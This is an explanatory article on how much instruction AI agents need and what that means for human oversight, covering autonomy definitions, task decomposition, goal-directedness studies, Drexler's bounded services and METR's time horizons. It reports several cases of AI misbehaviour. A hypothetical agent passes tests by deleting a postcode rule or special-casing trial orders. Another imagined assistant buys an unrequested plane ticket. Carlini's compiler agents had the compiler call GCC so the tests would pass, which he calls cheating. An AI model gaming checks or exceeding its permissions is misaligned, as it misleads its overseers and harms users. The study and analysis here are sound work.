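# How much instruction AI agents need for open-ended tasks, and what this means for oversight

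## What an agent is told and what it must work out

An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages. It repeatedly acts and reads the result. A plain chatbot returns text for a person to use, while an agent can take on a whole task, such as repairing a program or preparing a market survey, and choose many of the steps itself. The instructions a person must give beforehand range from a list of exact steps to one sentence naming a result. The amount of instruction affects cost, convenience, and oversight, which is people's ability to know what an agent is doing, judge it, and stop or correct it in time. People usually check work against what they asked for, so a short request gives them little to check against.

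*The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of AI agents, notes that no definition of the term is widely accepted. The definition above follows Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models.

### The agent and its harness

A model on its own produces only text. Engineers call the software around it the harness, or sometimes the scaffold. The United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) uses "harness" for the software and configuration through which a model receives context, uses tools, keeps track of its state and resumes work. Usage varies. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* reserves "scaffold" for the written material the model works from and "harness" for the loop that calls the model, while Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats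 the two words as synonyms. The Anthropic article also notes that anyone who tests "an agent" is testing a harness and a model together, so a finding that a model needs little instruction always applies to the model and its harness in combination.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Suppose an online shop is losing customers at the checkout, and its owner knows that one cause is an address form that rejects any postcode typed with a space. The owner asks the agent to fix the form. The harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, adds this request to a prompt that already contains general instructions, descriptions of the available tools and a note on permissions. The model responds with either a message for the owner or a request to use a tool, for example to run the shop's automatic tests. If it requests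 a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends everything back to the model. The model may then request the form's code, then a change to one line, then the tests again. The cycle ends when the model produces a message instead of a tool request, either to report the repair or to ask a question. A single request from the owner can lead to hundreds of tool calls before that message appears.

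So the owner's sentence is a small part of what the model works from. In Codex, the permissions note lists the folders the agent may write to and gives the rules for when it must ask before running a command. The owner may never have read it. Tool results matter just as much. For example, the output of a failing test can identify the faulty file, so the owner doesn't need to. A model can take in only so much text at once, so during long tasks Codex replaces the accumulated conversation with a shorter version once it passes a set threshold. A condition the owner stated at the start may then survive only in condensed form.

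### The four parts of an instruction

The person giving a task can supply up to four things. The goal is the result they want, and the method is the steps for getting there. The test of success is how anyone can tell that the result has been achieved. The limits are what the agent may not do, or may do only after asking. Background information, such as who the customers are, can help with all four.

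Model developers used to emphasize method more than they do now. Anthropic's *Be clear and direct*, which was still current in October 2025, recommended giving Claude instructions in sequential steps so that it would do a task exactly as the user wanted. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends stating the outcome, success criteria, constraints and context, and letting the model decide how to proceed. OpenAI's 2026 advice to ordinary users is similar. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new prompting guide tells users to stop overthinking*, it has four optional headings (goal, context, output format and boundaries) and recommends describing the process only when the process itself matters.

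The other parts have proved harder to drop. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* tells developers that they often need not prescribe every step but should still supply hard constraints, approval boundaries and success criteria. For unsupervised work, *Using GPT-6.2*, which covers OpenAI's newest models, advises developers to specify the outcome and the decisions that need the user.

*The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed more than 80% of the standing instructions in Claude Code, its coding agent, for its newer models and measured no loss on its coding evaluations. For example, it replaced a rule against writing comments in code by default with an instruction to write code that reads like the code around it. This is good evidence that a long list of general rules had become unnecessary for programming, where tests can catch many errors,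 but weaker evidence that the models need less information. The new instruction works because the agent can see from the surrounding files how many comments the programmers like. An agent working for a shop owner could not look up the owner's view on discounts if nobody had written it down.

The test of success can also run separately from the agent. Anthropic's *Best practices* for Claude Code describes a setting where the user states a condition and a separate evaluator checks it after every turn. The agent keeps working until the condition holds or the run stalls. A stricter version runs the check as a script and blocks the agent from finishing until the script passes, though the harness stops enforcing this after eight blocks in a row. Such checks exist because an agent's closing message is weak evidence that it succeeded. In Anthropic's example, an agent may report that it has booked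 a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation is in the database.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines how people divide these parts in practice, using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each to the person or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) and about 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write). Claude took around ten actions per prompt on average. Planning here includes choosing an approach, which is part of the method, so people mostly decided the broad method as well as the goal and left the details to Claude. The sample leaves out sessions that ran without a person present, where the agent's share of decisions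 is presumably larger.

### One task at four levels

The online shop example shows what gets left out as instructions get shorter. Many customers fill a basket, begin the checkout and leave without paying. The owner could bring in an agent at any of four levels.

| Instruction | Goal | Method | Test of success | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit this line: change the button's label from "Submit" to "Pay now" | Missing | Given | Obvious from the edit | Implied by the method |
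| Repair this fault by these steps: find the postcode rule and strip out spaces before it runs | Given | Given | Missing | Implied by the method |
| Make these tests pass: twelve trial orders that now fail | Implied by the tests | Missing | Given | Missing |
| Reduce abandoned checkouts | Given, as a direction only | Missing | Missing | Missing |

The instruction for the single edit leaves out the goal, which does no harm. The agent can change the label without knowing that the owner hopes a clearer one will keep customers from leaving, and the owner is responsible if that hope is mistaken.

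In the postcode repair, the agent knows what should change but has not been told how to confirm that it did. It could follow every step correctly and still leave the fault in place, because the payment company's system applies a second postcode rule. A careful agent would place a trial order to check, although the instruction does not include this step.

An agent asked to fix twelve failing tests is in the opposite position. This is a verifiable task, one whose result a computer can check automatically, and the agent can try whatever it likes until the tests pass. It could correct the postcode rule, but the tests would also pass if it deleted the rule, so that parcels went out to addresses that do not exist, or wrote code that recognises the twelve trial orders and lets only those through. The tests stand in for the real goal, a checkout that works, and a solution can pass them without meeting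 that goal or meet the goal and still fail them. Anthropic's engineers report that the model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking problem as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected answer.

"Reduce abandoned checkouts" is an open-ended task because it specifies neither a method nor a standard of success. The agent has to find out why people leave, which may be because a delivery charge appears late in the checkout, they have to create an account, the page is slow, or they were only browsing. It also has to decide what to measure, how large a fall would count as success, over what period, and compared with what. If the shop measures abandoned checkouts as a share of those begun, hiding the checkout button from hesitant customers would improve the figure without increasing sales. The owner probably also has firm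 views on discounts, fraud checks, and emails to people who left without buying, but has not mentioned any of them.

None of the four instructions states any limits. This hardly matters for the two that include a method, because an agent that performs only the listed steps has little room to do anything else. An owner who leaves out the method also removes the limits it implied, and has to notice this and write them separately. This is why OpenAI's advice to drop the steps but keep constraints and approval boundaries makes sense.

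An instruction is underspecified when it leaves out something the agent needs in order to do what the person wants. An omission is not always a defect. For example, "Make these tests pass" leaves out the method on purpose, and a capable agent can supply one. But the tests don't show whether the agent may delete the postcode rule, and the code may not either.

### Three senses of autonomy

People who call an agent "autonomous" may mean any of three things, which can easily differ for the same agent. Capability autonomy is what the agent can complete without help. Granted autonomy is what people allow it to do without approval. Exercised autonomy is how far it actually proceeds without stopping or being stopped. Some schemes instead grade autonomy by the role left to the user, from operator to observer.

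A highly capable agent can have little permission to act on its own. Claude Code's default settings, for example, require the user to approve each action, however capable the model is. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share passed 40% by 750 sessions. Much of that increase probably reflects growing trust, though some of it may be people changing a default they never liked.

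The autonomy that agents exercise can also lag behind their capability. In early 2026 Anthropic compared an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR with data from actual use of Claude Code. METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours, meaning that it could complete software tasks that take a human expert that long about half the time. In Claude Code, the median stretch of uninterrupted work lasted about 45 seconds, and the 99.9th percentile was about 42 minutes. Anthropic concedes that the comparison is loose, because one figure counts human working time and the other counts minutes on the clock, and a fast model may do hours of human work in a few minutes. The trend is better evidence that something besides capability was limiting the length of these stretches. The longest ones nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, and they grew smoothly,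 with no jump when a new model came out.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* warns developers that GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask a question when the answer could change the result, and that it may stop where the user expected it to make a reasonable assumption and continue. In these cases, the agent has high capability and permission but exercises little autonomy. The guide includes sample wording for getting the model to continue.

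The opposite mismatch is giving an unreliable system broad authority. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, imagine a user who asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the company running the service could have required approval for purchases, and the user could have chosen not to let the assistant make purchases.

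An agent can exercise a lot of autonomy without being very capable. When Anthropic had a model score agents' actions for autonomy from 1 to 10, routine checks on whether a computer system was still running averaged 8.0. Nobody directs these checks, and a far weaker model could do them. An agent can also exercise more autonomy than anyone meant to grant, for instance if the shop's harness happens to include a working key to the discount system.

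Anthropic concludes that the model, the user and the product together produce the autonomy seen in practice. Testing a model before release can therefore show a good deal about its capability, but much less about how autonomously it will work for a particular shop owner.

### Where the question came from

Economists have long studied a version of this problem as principal–agent theory, in which one party, the principal, delegates work to another whose information and incentives differ. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to AI. It treats agency as a matter of degree and names four characteristics that increase it. The first is underspecification, the degree to which a system can accomplish a goal "without a concrete specification of how the goal is to be accomplished". The others are directness of impact (acting without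 a human in between), goal-directedness and long-term planning. The paper gives the example of a literature review. With a search engine, the user types queries, opens papers and compiles notes. A more agentic system takes the topic and does the rest, so the user no longer chooses which papers to include and may not be able to.

Underspecification here means a system's ability to accomplish a goal without being told how, though the word now often refers to a defect in an instruction. Chan and colleagues also distinguished agency from autonomy, since many factory robots run for long periods without an operator but do only one fixed task in an enclosed place. They wanted to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do, but they insisted that calling a system an agent does not shift any responsibility away from people.

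Later in 2023, Shavit and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, proposed "agenticness", the degree to which a system can adapt and reach difficult goals in complicated settings with little human supervision. They broke it into goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability and independent execution. They describe agentic systems as ones whose behaviour nobody has specified in advance, but they do not make the lack of a specified method one of the four components. They give more attention to the parties around the agent, as the cheesecake case suggests.

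*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) separates autonomy from the complexity of the goal, and adds two more dimensions, efficacy (how much the agent can affect its surroundings) and generality. Its autonomy scale has six levels, adapted from the one for self-driving cars. At the lowest level, the system acts only as the principal dictates. In the middle, it does most tasks alone but relies on the principal for critical decisions, and at the highest level it does everything without oversight. The scale is easy to grasp, but it combines what a system can do with how closely people supervise it, so a capable agent that needs human approval to act has no clear place on it. The paper's treatment of goals is more useful for the shop. It observes that adding a constraint makes a goal more complex. "Reduce abandoned checkouts without offering discounts"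 is a longer instruction than "Reduce abandoned checkouts" and also a harder task, so more instruction does not always leave the agent with less to work out.

A model that needs less instruction is more useful because writing out the method takes work, and is often the part of a task that needs the most expertise. An owner who can list the steps for the postcode repair has already diagnosed the fault. Less instruction also makes supervision harder, for the same reason. Anyone can check an agent's actions against a written method, even without knowing why the steps are right. If the agent is given only a goal, the supervisor has to judge whether each choice was a sensible way to reach it, which takes much of the expertise that delegating was supposed to save. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel hold that higher autonomy comes only through a reduction in "the frequency and strength of external direction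 or oversight". This is partly true by definition, since they define autonomy as acting without external direction or control, but an owner can stop giving steps and still inspect results or withhold permissions. Approving each step, though, becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Anthropic estimated that a human was involved in some way in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on the most complex.

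## Breaking up a task and pursuing a goal

An agent given a goal but no method has to work out the method itself. One way is task decomposition, dividing the task into smaller steps that can be done and checked separately. Another is goal pursuit, choosing steps toward an outcome and revising them based on results. Most agents do some of both, but the two require different kinds of supervision.

The shop's postcode repair is a fixed list of steps. In pseudocode, a rough notation for the logic of a program, it looks like this:

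```
steps = [ find the postcode rule,
          strip out spaces before the rule runs,
          save the file ]

for each step in steps:
    do the step
stop
```

"Reduce abandoned checkouts" calls for a loop:

```
history = empty

repeat:
    step   = choose the next step, given the goal and the history
    result = do the step
    add the step and its result to the history
until the goal is reached, or the time or money runs out
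```

The list ends after its last step, even if customers still can't enter their postcodes, while the loop continues until they can or the budget runs out. A supervisor can read the whole list before anything runs. The loop's later steps depend on the results of earlier ones, so the supervisor can check only the goal, the stopping rule and the tools in advance.

Real systems fall between these two, and it helps to ask three separate questions about them:

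- Who divides the task: a person, an ordinary program or the agent?
- Can the division change once work has begun?
- Does any part of the system track the final outcome?

An agent can divide a task into steps without pursuing the goal. It might draw up its own list of steps for the checkout and follow it to the end without ever looking at sales. It might also rewrite the list whenever a step fails, say because a file has moved, and still never check whether more customers pay. Only an agent that compares the outcome with the goal has a reason to try something else when a step goes as planned but doesn't help.

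*Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026), a guide for software engineers, separates the number of agents from how much each agent may do by itself, since one agent can pursue a goal and a thousand can work through a list. Osmani also distinguishes handing over a bounded task, while the person stays close enough to interrupt, from letting an agent work until some condition holds, such as a web page becoming usable in under a second. Osmani considers the second arrangement useful only if a computer can measure the condition.

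### How errors add up

If each step of a task succeeds 99% of the time and one failure ruins the whole task, a 100-step task succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Dividing the task into steps doesn't improve these odds by itself, but it creates places to check the work. One simple check is to attempt each step three times and take the majority answer. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least two are right is 0.99³ + 3 × 0.99² × 0.01, or about 99.97%, and all 100 steps succeed about 97% of the time.

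| Steps in a row | One attempt per step | Majority of three per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99.7% |
| 100 | 37% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 74% |
| 10,000 | Practically zero | 5% |

Voting depends on three conditions. The attempts have to fail independently, because three copies of a model that share a blind spot will agree on the same wrong answer. The right answer also has to be the most likely one at every step. If a model gets some step right only 40% of the time, taking the majority of three attempts lowers that to 35%. Finally, a program has to be able to tell when two answers agree, which is easy for moves in a board game but hard for paragraphs of advice to a shop owner.

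The assumption that one failure ruins the whole task fits an agent that follows a fixed list of steps better than one that works in a loop. An agent that runs the tests after each change can notice a mistake and go back, so its chance of finishing depends on both how often it makes errors and how often it catches them.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied decomposition and voting to an extremely long task, the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. In earlier experiments, leading models had usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but with more disks their success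 rate fell to zero.

The team's system, MAKER, made a separate model call for each move. Each call received a strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returned the next move and the resulting position, and the system passed both to the next call. MAKER used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and fairly cheap OpenAI model. The team had estimated error rates on a sample of steps and found that more advanced reasoning models cost more and were not much more accurate on single moves.

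For each move the system kept asking until one answer led every other by *k* votes. If the right answer comes up with probability *p*, and a single wrong answer competes with it, the right one wins with probability

*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ)

With an error rate of one in a thousand, a lead of two votes would leave about one wrong move in a million, which is too many for this puzzle. A lead of three, which the team used, leaves about one in a billion. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the computation required rises only slightly faster than the length of the task.

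The size of the pieces matters far more. If each agent produced 1,000 moves at a time with 99% accuracy per move, fewer than one attempt in 20,000 would be entirely correct. The whole task would then cost about 17,000 times as much as with one move per agent, according to the paper's formula.

The system also threw away any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), because the team had noticed that such answers came from a confused model. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten. Throwing away the long and misformatted answers helped mainly by making errors in different votes more independent. If errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two moves in the entire puzzle, but this happened much more often when the team kept those answers. One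 move took 18 rounds of voting to settle, for no obvious reason.

MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. This is strong evidence that unreliable parts can reliably carry out a very long plan, but not that they can find one. Meyerson and colleagues make the same distinction between "insights" and "execution". People supplied the strategy, decided that one move was one step, and wrote the format for passing the position along. A short ordinary program also solves the puzzle, as the paper accepts. In terms of the three questions, people divided the task, the division could not change, and no call tracked the outcome. If someone had moved a disk by hand halfway through, no part of the system would have been responsible for noticing and planning a way back.

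The team did try a version in which agents proposed ways to split a problem and other agents voted on the proposals. They call the results on multiplying large numbers promising, but multiplication has a textbook method for splitting the problem into steps and an answer anyone can check.

### Which tasks divide

A long job can consist of many short tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which reports the length of tasks that agents can complete, treats 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A thousand people could each do one problem. METR contrasts this with debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals new problems "that only make sense if you know what you already tried".

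The Towers of Hanoi complicates the rule. Each move depends on the one before, so people couldn't work on it at the same time, yet it divides perfectly among agents taking turns because the next agent can see everything it needs from the position of the disks. Debugging can't be summarized so compactly. The next person needs to know about failed attempts, half-formed suspicions and the reason for an odd-looking line of code, and much of this is lost in the handover.

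*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) models this loss formally. When several agents share a strictly sequential task, each handover adds communication overhead and requires the receiving agent to reconstruct what its predecessor knew. The losses can compound, since a poor reconstruction at one step degrades what the next agent receives. A single agent avoids both problems. The paper recommends adding a handover only where it brings in a new observation or ability, as a reviewer does. In its example, three workers who each err 10% of the time produce at least one error in 27% of jobs, and a reviewer roughly halves how much combining their work multiplies the risk.

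*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of agent team in 260 configurations, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. The single agents and teams had the same tools, prompts and total computing budget. On financial analysis, where agents can look into separate matters and combine their findings, a team with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than one agent. On a planning game in which each step constrains the next, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than one agent. Teams whose members worked separately amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times when a coordinator checked the work first.

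The direction of this effect is more trustworthy than its size. Because the total budget was fixed, each member of a team had less computing to work with than a lone agent, which explains some of the loss. A company that spent more might see a smaller penalty. The statistical model that Kim and colleagues fitted also explains only about 37% of the variation in performance, although it identified the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations.

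The shop's open-ended task has both kinds of part. One agent could read customer complaints while another timed the pages and a third compared delivery charges with competitors'. Deciding what to change is harder to divide, because a new delivery charge changes which customers reach the payment page, and therefore how to interpret every figure measured there.

### Drexler's case for bounded services

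If large tasks divide well enough, people might never need to build agents that pursue broad goals. Eric Drexler, then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made the fullest case for this before today's agents existed. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed a large and growing collection of AI services. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as something that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler was responding to a literature that pictured very advanced AI as one powerful agent acting to bring about some preferred state of the world.

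1. People value AI for the tasks it performs, such as driving a car or designing a spacecraft, and no single task requires every ability.
2. A general ability to handle new tasks can come from services that develop other services. Designing, testing and upgrading an AI system are themselves tasks, so the system in use doesn't have to improve itself.
3. High intelligence is compatible with a narrow job. A translation system could draw on vast knowledge of the world and still do nothing except turn one text into another.
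4. Big projects already divide. In engineering design, one service could discuss the client's wishes, another turn them into specifications, and others generate, simulate and score designs. Human engineers organise the work in much the same way.
5. A collection of services does not automatically behave as a single agent. Some can compete for a job or criticise each other's proposals, and a person can consult one without the other.
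6. People can keep the strategic decisions without falling behind. Speed favours AI control in missile defence or rapid trading, but strategy takes longer, and a system that could make excellent decisions could also offer excellent options.

Drexler concludes that there is little practical reason to build general agents with broad goals, and that services give people more places to test, limit and compare what AI does. He accepts agents as one kind of service, as long as their tasks are bounded. Meyerson and colleagues, who split a task into tiny steps, similarly claim that an agent that sees one move of a puzzle has little scope to do harm, and that people can audit it in isolation.

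Some of the premises are more secure than others. Services that develop other services look more plausible now than in 2019, since AI does much of the programming at leading laboratories. The premise that big projects can be divided into smaller tasks is true of the projects Drexler chose, but human engineers also hold meetings, change the specification halfway through and rely on a chief engineer who keeps the whole design in mind. The findings on sequential planning suggest that work suffers without such a person.

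### The replies

Holden Karnofsky made a related proposal for "tool AI", which calculates the best action and displays it for a person to use or ignore, as a map application displays a route. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues against this proposal, expecting such tools to lose out to agents for two reasons.

The economic reason is that people slow things down. If a human reviewer accounts for half the time a trading system takes to decide, no improvement to the rest can make it more than twice as fast. Reviewers also lose their skill as they come to rely on the system. Gwern writes that in chess played by teams of people and computers, the human first chose the moves, then picked among the computer's suggestions, and later mostly prepared openings, because human interference had begun to lose games. Someone who asks for directions would usually rather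 be at the destination, and buyers likewise want the result rather than instructions for reaching it.

Gwern's other reason is that agents will be more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to examine, which experiment to run and how long to think will learn more from the same resources than one that passively receives its inputs. Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always give advice instead of acting. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when acting doesn't help. It also covers only performance, so someone who accepts it could still prefer a slightly worse system that is easier to stop.

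Part of this argument doesn't apply to Drexler's proposal, since his services may act and may choose their own data within a task. He and Gwern mainly disagree about how many valuable decisions are too fast and frequent for people to stay involved. Programmers' use of Claude Code gives each view some support. People kept most of the planning decisions, as Drexler would expect, but experienced users turned on automatic approval more often, and Gwern predicted that people would check less. Commercial pressure has so far favoured Gwern's view. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, observes that laboratories are trying to build agents because their customers want them.

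A tool's advice might also lead its user to turn it into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* describes a hypothetical case in which someone asks a planning tool for the best way to reach a goal with the resources available. The tool is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it act.

A more damaging objection to Drexler is that a divided system can pursue a goal as a whole. Suppose the shop buys four bounded services. One measures abandoned checkouts each night, another proposes ten changes to the page, a third writes the code, and a scheduler keeps the version with the fewest abandoned checkouts and restarts the process the next evening. Each service finishes its small job and stops, but the system as a whole chooses and revises steps in light of results, which is the definition of goal pursuit. Over a few months it might well end up hiding the checkout button from hesitant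 customers, and someone who examined the services one at a time would not find one that aimed at this result.

Drexler anticipated much of the objection. He grants that people could combine services into a full agent, that agent-like behaviour might emerge from the services' interactions without anyone intending it, and that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He also expects someone to build the general agents unless others actively prevent it. His remaining defence is that people can change or add parts in a divided system. The shop owner can replace the scheduler, put a person in its place, or add a service that criticises each proposal. This is a real advantage, but only if the owner knows where in the system the outcome feeds back into the next choice. Dividing the work into small pieces does not remove that feedback, and can make it harder to see.

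### Blocking the usual route

A system's behaviour can show that it is pursuing a goal even when we don't know how it was designed. The simplest test is to block the usual route to the outcome and see whether the system finds another. If the owner locks the file that contains the postcode rule, a program following the fixed list will stop with an error. An agent pursuing the goal might instead strip the spaces in the customer's browser, before the postcode reaches the rule. Whether it should work around a file that somebody locked on purpose is a question about permission. It is also useful to unlock the file afterwards and see whether the system returns to the simpler repair, since one that has only memorised two routes may not.

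Failure in this test is ambiguous. The agent may have no interest in another route, or it may be unable to find one. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", and they score it as

(actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

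If random choices would build a tower 15 cm high and a model's skills would allow 17 cm, the model scores 0.5 for building one of 16 cm. A model that builds as high as its skills allow scores 1, however skilled it is.

It is hard to determine how well a model's abilities would allow it to perform. The researchers used a simulated world of three to five blocks and split each task into subtasks. To build the tallest two-block tower, for example, a model has to estimate each block's height from measurements that have an error of about 10% and can be repeated without limit. They tested height estimation alone, then simulated how tall a tower the model would build if it measured as carefully throughout the full task as it did in that test. Other tasks involved building two towers of nearly equal height, with random disturbances and irrelevant Wikipedia passages added.

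None of the eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic clearly used its full abilities on the tasks that required measuring. All of them measured each block fewer times when measuring was one stage of a larger job than when it was the whole job. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each only once and built a poor tower. Telling a model to "really go for it" narrowed the gap somewhat but did not close it.

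The study also included a version of the blocked-route test, in which the model had to build a tower of 15 blocks. The tower collapsed at a height the researchers had set, and the model could either rebuild it or give up. The models' willingness to rebuild mostly matched their main scores, except for the Gemini models.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models because those models kept inventing the simulation's replies, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents. The method is more relevant to them, as is the finding that a model can have a skill and not use it in the middle of a long task. However, the method depends on the assumption that small subtasks draw out a model's full effort.

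In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested an agent built on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, which moved one square at a time through a small maze. In one version, a locked door blocked the path to the goal and the agent had to fetch a key, which it did successfully in all 100 runs. The researchers then removed the door and left the key. The agent still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and a key lay on one of them, the agent collected the key 67% of the time and reached the goal slightly less often than in an identical maze without a key.

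The perfect score with the door is weaker evidence than it looks, because the agent could see the whole maze from the start and its instructions explained the symbols for key and door, so it could plan the detour in advance. The useless key is more informative, because it showed that the agent was partly drawn to keys themselves. Someone who had watched only the runs with a door would have concluded that the agent fetched keys because it needed them.

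Arghal and colleagues conclude that behaviour alone is not enough to establish what an agent is aiming for, particularly since a system with other aims could behave well whenever doing so served those aims. They also examined the model's internal activity and recovered from it a rough map of the maze and some of the moves the model was about to make. This is a promising addition, although a maze of at most 15 by 15 squares is much simpler than a shop.

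Too much persistence is a separate failing, and a model that skimps on measurement may still show it. *Just Do It!?* (2025) studied agents that operate a computer and found what it calls blind goal-directedness, where an agent pursues a goal without regard to whether it is safe, feasible or sensible in context. The study also tested prompts that asked the agents to consider these things, or to pause and reflect before each step. The prompts helped but left much of the behaviour in place. For GPT-4.1, prompting cut the rate of blind behaviour from 84.4% to 44.4%, but the rate at which the agent completed what it was pursuing also fell, from 54.1% to 31.1%.

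### A compiler built by sixteen agents

In February 2026 the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini published *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, which describes an experiment that is hard to classify under any of these distinctions. He set 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6, then a new model, to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of code at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler could build the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, for three families of processor, and it passed 99% of the tests in most standard collections.

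The agents worked without Carlini present. A simple loop restarted each one whenever it finished, and no agent coordinated the others. An agent claimed a job by writing a small file naming it, so that the others would choose something else. Judging by who supplied what, the project seems more mixed than the almost pure goal pursuit this setup suggests.

| Part of the instruction | What Carlini supplied | What the agents chose |
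|---|---|---|
| Goal | A compiler written from scratch, compatible with the existing compiler GCC and able to build Linux | Nothing of substance |
| Method | A few design decisions, specialist roles, the advice to work in small pieces | The next job, the code, how to merge conflicting changes, what to note down for later sessions |
| Test of success | Test collections, build scripts, automatic checks on new code, comparison with GCC | Which failure to work on |
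| Limits | Isolated machines without internet access, no outside software components | One way round a limit, described below |

Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the environment the agents worked in. He writes that the checks had to be "nearly perfect", or the agents would solve the wrong problem. When new features began to break old ones near the end, he added stricter automatic checks. He assigned some agents to remove duplicated code, speed up the compiler, criticise the design or write documentation.

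Carlini also stepped in when the agents could no longer divide the work effectively. As long as hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could take a different one. But building the Linux kernel was a single enormous test. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' work, so 16 agents were no better than one. Carlini had GCC compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler compile the rest. If the result failed, the fault lay somewhere in the smaller group, so different agents could work on different faults. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, which required a further technique. The agents decided how to divide the work from hour to hour and could revise those decisions, but a person found the new way to divide it when the task resisted division.

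The agents also hit an obstacle that nobody had planned for. On one family of processors, Linux starts in an old 16-bit mode and allows only 32 kilobytes of code for that stage. The compiler's output was more than 60 kilobytes. The agents couldn't shrink it, so they had the compiler call GCC for that stage. Linux then started, which is what the tests checked, but the compiler now depended on another compiler when it was supposed to work independently. Carlini says that Claude "simply cheats here". A program following fixed steps would have stopped at the size limit. The workaround is good evidence that the agents were pursuing a goal, and it shows that their goal was closer to the tests than to the original request.

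The finished compiler also produced slower code than GCC does with all its optimisations turned off, and its assembler and linker, which handle the final stages of building a program, were still unreliable. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. According to Willison (2026), Lattner thinks that AI has automated implementation and that this makes design and stewardship matter more. That matches the table, where Carlini's contributions are mostly about what to build and how to know that it works.

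This arrangement suits a compiler unusually well. Programmers have spent decades writing tests for C compilers, and the agents could use GCC to find the right answer to almost any question they had. The shop owner who wants fewer abandoned checkouts has no successful version of the same shop to compare each change with.

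## Task length as a measure of unaided work

Carlini's compiler was a single project with unusually good tests. Comparing agents with one another, or with last year's agents, requires many tasks and a common scale. METR's scale is the time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that an agent completes about half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) credits METR's chart of models' horizons with convincing many people that AI is advancing exponentially and encouraging calls to slow its development.

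### How METR arrives at the number

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. The 97 tasks from the HCAST collection are mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and take a person between one minute and about 30 hours. Another seven, from the RE-Bench collection, are machine-learning research problems of about eight hours each. The team wrote the remaining 66, which are single decisions that take a programmer between one and 30 seconds, because the oldest models could do nothing longer.

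| Human time | Example |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a fault in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Speed up a program that tests trading strategies, aiming for a factor of 30, by writing code for a graphics processor |

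Each HCAST task consists of written instructions (usually between a sentence and a few paragraphs), some starting files, and a program that scores the result.

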